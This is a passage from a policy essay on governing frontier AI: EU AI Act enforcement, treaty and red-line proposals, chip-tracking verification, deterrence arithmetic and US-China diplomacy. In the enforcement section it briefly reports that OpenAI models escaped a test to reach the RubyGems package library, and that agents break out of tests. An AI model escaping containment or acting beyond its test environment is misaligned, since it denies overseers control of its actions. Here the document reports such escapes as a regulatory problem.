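The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the maximum. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

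A fine of that size still might not change a company's biggest decisions. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €1 billion by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so the company would still gain €400 million even if it were certain to pay. The power to take a model off the market is a better deterrent in such a case, because losing its European customers could cost the company much more than the fine.

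The Commission can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a developer in talks about a systemic risk can offer to take certain measures, and the Commission can make the offer binding. For instance, a company might offer to test every year whether an auditor can steal its model weights. Once the Commission had accepted the offer, missing the test would be an offence, without any parliament having to pass a new law.

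### The first months of enforcement

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models, much as the British institute does. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*). The EU eventually tested Mythos after a months-long delay that followed American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission's new powers address a company's reluctance to share its model, but not a government's order forbidding the company to share it.

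The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data.

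The summer's break-ins became the first real test of the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies were reporting incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

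In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to report this as the Act requires. A legal duty to report is better than a promise, but it only works if the company notices the incident and the regulator notices that a report is missing.

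In late November, campaigners and some members of the European Parliament were still urging the EU to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, market removal and fines. It's too early to call the European Commission timid. When it gained similar powers over social media platforms in 2023, it opened formal cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes. The Commission also says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that informal talks are its first choice and that it keeps its formal powers in reserve.

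Staffing is a more lasting problem. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Agence Europe). In July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, but the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission could hire them fairly easily if it had the budget, but it can't do much about pressure from the American president. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law that summer, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission will have to consider that threat before it withdraws an American model from the market.

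### Models that never leave the company

The Act applies to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, but a developer can use a model in dangerous ways before offering it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and calls it an "open question" whether the Act covers such use.

The doubt comes from two exemptions. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say current rules don't apply in those phases. The Commission disagrees. It says a developer's duties last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired,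 and that it can act on a loss of control during testing if this affects the EU's market.

For a developer based in California, the position is roughly this:

| What the company does | Whether the AI Act applies |
|---|---|
| Sells a model in the EU | Yes |
| Tests a model that it plans to sell in the EU | Yes according to the Commission; critics point to the exemption for testing |
| Uses an unreleased model internally to provide a service to European customers | Probably, because the Commission counts internal use that is essential to a service as placing a model on the market |
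| Uses an unreleased model only for its own AI research in California | Doubtful |

The last row includes using each new model to build the next, which is the activity Amodei most wants to slow down. A court might accept the Commission's broad reading, but ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale achieves nothing if the company isn't selling it. The Commission could fine the company, but its officials couldn't switch off a model in California.

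It does have some indirect leverage, because the company will probably want to sell its next model in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests clarifying what companies must do after an incident, which could include restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. Such a restriction would help with agents that break out of tests. Pandit also points out that a company can say it has shut down the model involved and is now using a different one.

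A developer's home government is better placed to deal with internal use. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

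These laws show that governments can make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents without a treaty. But the laws mainly require transparency, and neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with what a frontier company earns from a release. Congress could override the state laws with a weaker federal one, and a developer in Beijing that does no business in California can ignore California's law.

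### Red lines and an agency to police them

European leaders want a global agreement as well as their own law. Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the EU is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, as Uuk reports. Other proposals are more specific about what such an agreement would ban or require.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that are never acceptable, and to enforce those limits strongly. Governments are about to miss that deadline. The signatories' examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance,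 and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Any state could join such an agreement, but its prohibitions on model behaviour would achieve little without the United States and China.

Critics object that such limits are hard to apply. Suppose governments ban models that can copy themselves to other computers. A model that succeeds only occasionally may not do so during a test, so even an absolute ban needs an agreed test and a tolerated error rate. Supporters can reply that legislators routinely handle such difficulties. The AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including some forms of social scoring, and officials wrote guidance on borderline cases. This reply works well for bans on uses but less well for bans on capabilities, because developers often can't tell what a model can do until they have trained it.

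An international agency could run those tests. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits and safety tests, and the agency could restrict how the developer deployed its model. Every state that has a frontier developer, or to which one might move, would need to join.

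The usual objection is that AI is harder to control than uranium, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, and the same chips can train a dangerous model or predict the weather. Advocates answer that training a frontier model still takes a vast number of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so inspectors could count the chips. Inspections would work for training, but they wouldn't stop the spread of a model whose weights have already leaked.

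Another weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't force a state to comply. An AI agency built the same way could publicly report that an American or Chinese company had crossed a limit, but that company's government could veto the response. Altman's proposal would give the agency more authority, which governments would have to be willing to grant.

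### Trade as the penalty

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) tries to solve the enforcement problem by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

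Suppose a small country earns €2 billion a year by hosting AI developers who want to avoid regulation, and €10 billion by exporting to members. If an import ban threatened even a third of those exports, the country would stand to lose more by staying out than it gained. It would then have a reason to regulate, even if no international inspector entered a company's offices. The standard could also require each country to regulate models used only inside a company, which the AI Act may not cover.

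Not every country would have to join at the start, but the founders would need large markets or control of the chip supply. The main objection is that the scheme works on small countries but fails on the most important ones. If the United States stayed out, members would have to stop importing American products made with AI, which now include a great deal of software. Few governments could withstand that, and Trump's reaction to a fine for one company suggests he would respond harshly to an embargo.

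The United States and China could found the scheme rather than be its targets. Both would then have a strong interest in stopping developers from moving to a country with laxer rules. So the scheme is a promising way to extend an agreement between the two, but a poor way to reach one.

### Sharing development, or stopping it

Some proposals would take frontier development away from competing companies. They are modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. In the mildest version, governments would fund a shared laboratory for safety research, and companies would carry on as before. Any group of willing states could start such a laboratory.

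Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). They proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. The United States and China would both have to join, because otherwise the ban would not cover the companies it was mainly meant to restrict.

A single laboratory would end the race, but it would also concentrate enormous power in whoever ran it. The proposal counters that many governments would share control and the benefits, whereas today a few executives hold much of that power with no public mandate. That criticism of the present is fair, but a world monopoly that behaved badly would have no competitors, unlike a company today. CERN is also a less reassuring precedent than it seems, because its founding convention keeps it out of military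 work and requires it to make its results public. A frontier laboratory would have to guard its weights closely, even from its members' defence ministries, which would all want a copy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, opposes building superintelligence for now because it thinks doing so would likely cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement to halt development until it can proceed safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban and pressure countries that stayed out.

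The cap is very strict, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which California's law begins to apply. But a fixed cap would weaken as developers learned to get more from the same compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the cap in two years would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is almost the EU level. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training.

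Critics of MIRI's proposed halt mainly object that it would give up whatever medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth better models might bring, to avoid a disaster that many experts think unlikely. MIRI replies that governments can restart development later, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That argument requires only that disaster be likely enough to justify the delay, and experts disagree very widely about how likely it is. Even a government that took the danger seriously would find the ban on research hard to accept, because officials would have to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on. A paper about making training cheaper can look much the same whether its author wants to build a superintelligence or only to spend less on electricity.

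## Verifying and enforcing an agreement

A government that limits its own AI developers will want to know whether other governments are limiting theirs. Without that assurance, it faces the same dilemma as the developers in the payoff tables. Any international agency would need evidence from inside data centres, whose owners have good reasons to refuse outsiders access.

### What inspectors could observe

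Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence, all of them incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How much computing a country or company could do | What the chips are doing, and for whom |
| Data centres | Where large numbers of chips are | Whether they are training a model or doing other work |
| Power use | Roughly how hard a site is working | Whether the load comes from AI or, say, cryptocurrency mining |
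| Records of training runs | The compute and data behind a model | Whether the records are genuine and complete |
| Staff | Plans and secret projects with no outward sign | Whether people know enough, and dare to speak |
| Test records | What a model could do when someone tested it | Whether the company is using that same model |

New chips are the easiest of these to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those companies could track each chip from the factory to the data centre.

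Chips already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but only 15% to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million to an owner, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

### Checking a training run through its chips

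In 2023, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published a detailed design for checking what the chips had been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, divides the work between chipmakers, developers and inspectors:

1. Chipmakers install software that occasionally, at random moments, saves a copy of the part of a model in the chip's memory. The software also computes a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
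2. Developers keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer matches each hash to a transcript. Both sides then check, without exposing the developer's secrets, that the training in the transcript would really have produced that copy.
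5. Chip-producing countries track sales, so that inspectors can choose from a complete list of chips.

A genuine transcript shows how much compute went into the model and what data it learned from. Inspectors can also test the model for dangerous capabilities. If a developer can't explain a hash or refuses to cooperate, inspectors have grounds to suspect a breach.

Inspectors can keep their workload manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run and each of those chips holds a record of it, a sample of 230 has about a 90% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^230). Shavit estimated that detecting any run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA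 had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold don't have the security features the design needs, and that nobody had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds a way to do this, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

### Which checks are ready

Two later reports combine several methods so that the whole scheme doesn't fail if one method does. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start with measures governments could take immediately. Countries would declare their AI data centres, and inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread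 one training run over several sites.

Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because light travels only 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges this method the most practical for enforcing American export controls if inspectors follow up suspicious results. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings. Scher and Thiergart expected it to take at least two years to make such a system secure against a determined government.

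A commercial version already exists. Late in 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require chipmakers to track advanced chips. An industry association called the idea untested and potentially unworkable, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

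A tool that an American company runs for American officials won't reassure other governments much. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

Inspectors could use compute accounting to find out what chips are doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply a million chip-days in 100 days. If the operator can prove that 950,000 went to permitted work, at most 50,000 remain for anything else. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also use power meters, or devices that record data passing between chips, to check whether the declared jobs account for all the activity.

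*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that a country would have to prove: that its declared models came from the training it described, that those models meet the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no large hidden supply of chips. A country that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to detect it. If inspectors caught 95% of violations in known data centres but only 10% in hidden ones, the country would use a hidden one and face a 10% chance of being caught.

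The report proposes six layers of checks, each of which should eventually cover all four claims. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, external devices that record data traffic, and external devices that measure power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Usable now with the host country's consent, but labour-intensive |
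| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable fairly soon; nobody knows how many violations they would miss |
| Location signals | In limited commercial use; not yet secure against a determined state |
| Chip features that log activity | Basic versions exist; trustworthy logs need research and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Designs and research |
| Power meters combined with reruns of declared work | Research, with unsolved technical problems |

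Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But equipment that works against a hostile government is still some way off, and they say the technical layers can probably be evaded until research makes substantial progress.

More recent work hasn't changed the situation much. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but it does not cover hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it can't provide continuous monitoring. If governments reached an agreement today, they would have to rely mainly on physical inspections.

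### What a government would have to reveal

Inspectors who visit a data centre could steal its secrets. A company's model weights may be worth billions, and a state may run military work on the same chips. Shavit suggested taking the selected chips to a neutral site after removing the storage, so that inspectors needn't enter the data centre. Reruns could take place on a small cluster that both sides guard, but each side would first have to make sure the other hadn't tampered with the equipment.

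Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace missing technology. An inspector beside the machines can report where they are without a perfectly secure chip. But access is politically difficult. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the United States and the Soviet Union were divided in early 1963 over how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would allow on Soviet soil each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Later that year they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

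Governments could make a similar bargain on AI by limiting only the largest training runs. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to protect ordinary users from surveillance. They also warn that a verification system could concentrate information and power, so they want several parties to approve any action beyond checking, such as disabling chips. These precautions are sensible, but smaller runs would escape the rules, and that exemption matters more as training gets cheaper.

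### How many chips a forbidden run would need

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be five times the level at which California's law begins to apply. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum Shavit gives for Nvidia's H100, the run needs 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with 145,000 chips, which would draw about 200 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each.

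A site that size would be very hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their distinctive cooling equipment. In one researcher's test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. This was a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

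But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, the same model will take one twenty-seventh as much after three years. About 5,400 chips could then train it in 100 days, drawing 7.5 megawatts. Satellites that could easily detect the original training run would not work well at detecting this smaller one.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the compute needed halved each year, the run would still take about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts after three years. If it fell fivefold a year, fewer than 1,200 chips and 1.6 megawatts would be enough. Past gains may not continue. Researchers also usually measure them on general tests of performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability could fall faster or slower. AI systems that speed up research could also change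 the rate.

The same arithmetic shows how differently the proposed thresholds would work in practice.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in MIRI's draft agreement | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU's presumption of systemic risk | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's law | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban in two other proposals from 2025 | 290,000 | 405 MW |

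Satellites could help enforce the two higher thresholds. MIRI's draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would need much closer control, because 290 chips could go unnoticed in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft would therefore require chips to be moved into monitored facilities and switched off if inspectors couldn't verify their use.

Like MIRI's cap, any fixed threshold would weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, governments would have to lower a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 2 × 10^25 after three years to keep covering the same capability, and the rules would then apply to many more companies and universities. According to estimates from 2023, between 335 and 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

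Accounting for chips would also have to become more exact. The world's roughly 20 million frontier chips provide about 2 billion chip-days in 100 days. The original run needs 0.7% of that total, so an accounting error of 1% would be enough to hide it. Three years later, the run would need less than 0.03%.

A compute threshold is therefore useful for a few years but would work poorly as a permanent limit. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones should remain effective for longer, since neither depends on a building being large enough to see. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They say that even now, nobody can rule out a secret facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if its owner tries to conceal it. Inspectors need that search mainly for chips sold before an agreement starts, so governments would benefit from tracking sales well before they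 are ready to sign one.

### Limits after training

A model can become more dangerous after its main training run, through further training, better tools or more compute for each answer. MIRI's draft would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, 29 chips could do that much in 100 days. Satellite images and electricity use would not reveal so few chips, so inspectors would have to be monitoring them already.

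Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which has to move far more. The measure requires physical access but doesn't require seeing the company's code. It would do much less to stop a developer from using the chips for a dangerous purpose that needs only text, such as running a group of hacking agents.

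To control how a model is used, inspectors would need to know where every copy is. Strong security could keep a closed model's weights inside a few monitored data centres. But Shavit observed that a model whose weights have been copied elsewhere can run on ordinary consumer equipment, and he rejected surveillance of people's own computers as unethical. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to future research. States will struggle to check a promise not to misuse an existing model, though they can realistically check whether a certain model is being trained in breach of an agreement.

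### When cheating pays

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. If they have a 20% chance of detecting a secret programme each quarter, they have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of missing it all year, and so a 59% chance of finding it. With a 30% chance each quarter, the chance of finding it within a year rises to 76%.

Let a breach be worth 10 to the government that commits it, and let the penalty be 15.

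| Chance of detection each quarter | Chance within a year | Average penalty | Gain minus average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 76% | 11.4 | −1.4 |

A government gains by cheating in the first case but not in the second. The break-even point is about 24% a quarter, so a modest improvement in inspections could change its decision.

These figures assume that the cheat keeps the 10 even after inspectors catch it. If inspectors find the programme in time to make the cheat delete the model, it gains 10 only in the 41% of cases that escape detection. Its average result is then 4.1 − 8.9 = −4.8, so even the weaker inspections deter it. But the training run in the example lasts only 100 days, just over one quarter. If the evidence vanished when training ended, inspectors would have roughly one opportunity to find it, and even a 30% probability of detection would bring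 an average penalty of only 4.5. Lasting records such as Shavit's hashes help because later inspections can still uncover the breach.

The yearly figures also assume that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting a violation. A building that looks ordinary to satellites in January will probably still look ordinary in October. Combining unrelated methods is more reliable than repeating one. Three methods that each had a 10% chance of detection every quarter would together have a 72% chance within a year, enough to deter violations in this example. More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors examine 100 innocent sites every quarter and wrongly suspect 1% of them each time, they will raise four false alarms a year, so they need a way to investigate before anyone imposes a penalty.

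The gain and the penalty are harder to estimate confidently. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might value it at 100 rather than 10, and even a 76% chance of detection would then require a penalty above 130. The penalty must also be credible. If a government considering cheating thinks there is only a 50% chance that other countries will impose the penalty of 15, its average penalty at 76% detection falls from 11.4 to 5.7, which is less than the gain of 10.

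### Nuclear, chemical and ozone agreements

States have handled similar problems before, with mixed results.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons inspection | Montreal Protocol on ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants and radioactive traces | Ordinary chemical plants can make ingredients for weapons | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | Large data centres are visible, but their work isn't |
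| Actors | Few states can enrich uranium | Thousands of plants | Few producers, many users | Few developers now, perhaps many later |
| Penalties | Referral to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Loss of rights in the organisation, trade limits, referral to the UN | Limits on trade with non-members | None agreed |
| Benefits for joining | Help with nuclear power | Help with peaceful chemistry | Money to help developing countries switch | Possibly chips, models and training |

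The nuclear non-proliferation system is the usual model for AI agreements, because inspectors could account for chips much as they account for uranium. Shavit credits it with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries, while 33 have nuclear power. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. It has kept its weapons through years of sanctions, evidently because its government valued them more than anything the sanctions took away.

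Chemical weapons inspections can fail when a country's declaration is incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Russia's veto prevented the Security Council from imposing sanctions. Inspectors had verified the destruction only of what Syria showed them, and Koopmanschap and Barten identify the same weakness in checks on chips.

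The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, did best of the three. It phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*. In the 2010s, scientists detected an unexpected rise in one of the banned gases in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Governments also had an easier task than they would with AI, because industry could develop affordable substitutes for the banned substances, whereas an AI company has no harmless equivalent to sell in place of its most capable model.

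Frontier AI now resembles the nuclear case more than the chemical one, because training needs rare equipment and large sites. If the compute required keeps falling, AI will become more like the chemical case, with many small facilities that have legitimate uses. Inspectors would then depend more on countries wanting to cooperate, so benefits for members would matter more. For this reason, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends sharing safe applications of AI, as the nuclear and chemical organisations share peaceful technology. Like a similar bargain at the UN, this would offer little to the states that already have the best models.

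### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Success like the Montreal Protocol's is unusual. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. They found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that only those on trade and finance had consistently succeeded.

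The researchers estimated that 250,000 treaties exist, a figure that news and advocacy sites sometimes report as the number analyzed. The analysis could include only treaties that someone had studied. Arms control is also difficult to study this way, because nobody can observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without a treaty.

Hoffman and colleagues' most relevant finding for AI is that, outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only feature under negotiators' control with the potential to make treaties more effective. This supports the deterrence calculation, in which better detection achieves little if no penalty follows. It also suggests that an AI treaty consisting only of reports and annual meetings might achieve little.

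The evidence doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a given treaty work. Governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to follow, which would do well anyway. Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties worked by changing what governments regard as normal, rather than through slow legal processes. An AI agreement might therefore do some good before its inspectors were fully equipped, if ministers and engineers came to see secret training runs as disgraceful, though this would do little to stop a government that thought its survival depended on such a run.

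An AI agreement could partly copy the way trade agreements are enforced. When one country breaks trade rules, the country it has harmed can retaliate with tariffs, so enforcement doesn't depend on a vote in the Security Council. States that supply chips or the machines to make them could respond to a breach by stopping deliveries. Chip-tracking systems can't cut off chips already delivered, because they only report a chip's location. Foster plans to propose a stricter American law that would require an advanced chip to confirm a valid licence before it could connect. Such a system would make penalties quick and certain, but few governments would want to run their hospitals or armed forces on chips that a foreign rival could disable.

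## Securing cooperation between the United States and China

The inspections and penalties that could enforce an AI agreement would have to work first between the United States and China. According to the UN's scientific panel, about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. If every other country signed a limit on AI, it would cover the remaining 10%. If the United States also signed, the limit would cover 85%, but it would still not apply to Chinese companies, the nearest foreign competitors of American ones.

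These shares are approximate because they leave out clusters that outsiders haven't identified and count each machine in the country where it is located, regardless of who rents it. But no plausible correction would make any other country as important as the United States or China.

### The two governments' positions

The American government describes AI as a race that it intends to win. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, tells officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His administration uses "SI", short for superintelligence,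 to mean AI.

Trump was more open to dealing with China alone. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would refuse any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Together, his remarks rule out a global regulator and anything that would slow American companies much, but they leave room for an agreement with China on a few specific dangers.

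China's government wants the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supports creating an international institution for AI within the UN framework, and opposes exclusive groups of countries and barriers to technology. According to The Daily Jagran, Xi Jinping warned in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and offered to help developing countries build their own capacity.

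This position suits China's interests. Many developing countries share its views on access, and a demand for open technology is also a demand that the United States stop restricting chip sales. The position would burden Chinese developers very little, because the UN has no power to inspect them and China could veto any Security Council resolution granting that power. The American position suits the United States just as well, because it is ahead in AI.

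In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI. Its present status is hard to establish. The Daily Jagran's account of Xi's AI diplomacy in 2026 covers the Shanghai speech and a proposed open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, but doesn't mention the organisation. The omission is weak evidence about whether the organisation formally exists, though it suggests that Xi wasn't relying on it in his dealings with Trump. Even a fully staffed organisation couldn't limit most frontier developers unless the United States joined, which is very unlikely at present.

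### The wish to lead

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also thinks that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But if American interest in talks depends on that lead, it could disappear as Chinese models catch up. Chinese officials also have little reason to sign an agreement that keeps their companies in second place.

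Whether a limit preserves the American lead depends on its design. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some capability scale, the best Chinese model scores 90, and developers in each country gain 15 points a year. The Chinese developers are then 8 months behind. If both countries halve their pace, the gap stays at 10 points, but Chinese developers need 16 months to cover it. If both countries instead agree to a ceiling of 110, American developers reach it in 8 months and Chinese developers in 16, which ends the American lead. American officials would prefer the first design and Chinese officials the second, even if both groups were equally afraid of the technology.

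Some limits avoid this problem because they favour neither the leader nor the follower. Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead", but that keeping a person involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". A ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons would also favour neither side.

### Suspicion and export controls

Each government already accuses the other of breaking rules or abusing them. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. China's foreign ministry complained of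 "the abuse of export controls" and a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*).

Smuggling would cause bad feeling and also make an agreement harder to verify, because smuggled chips would be missing from the lists inspectors use. American officials who can't find those chips would reasonably doubt a Chinese declaration of what is in the country's data centres. The best approach is to begin with promises that need little checking while engineers work out how to check the rest.

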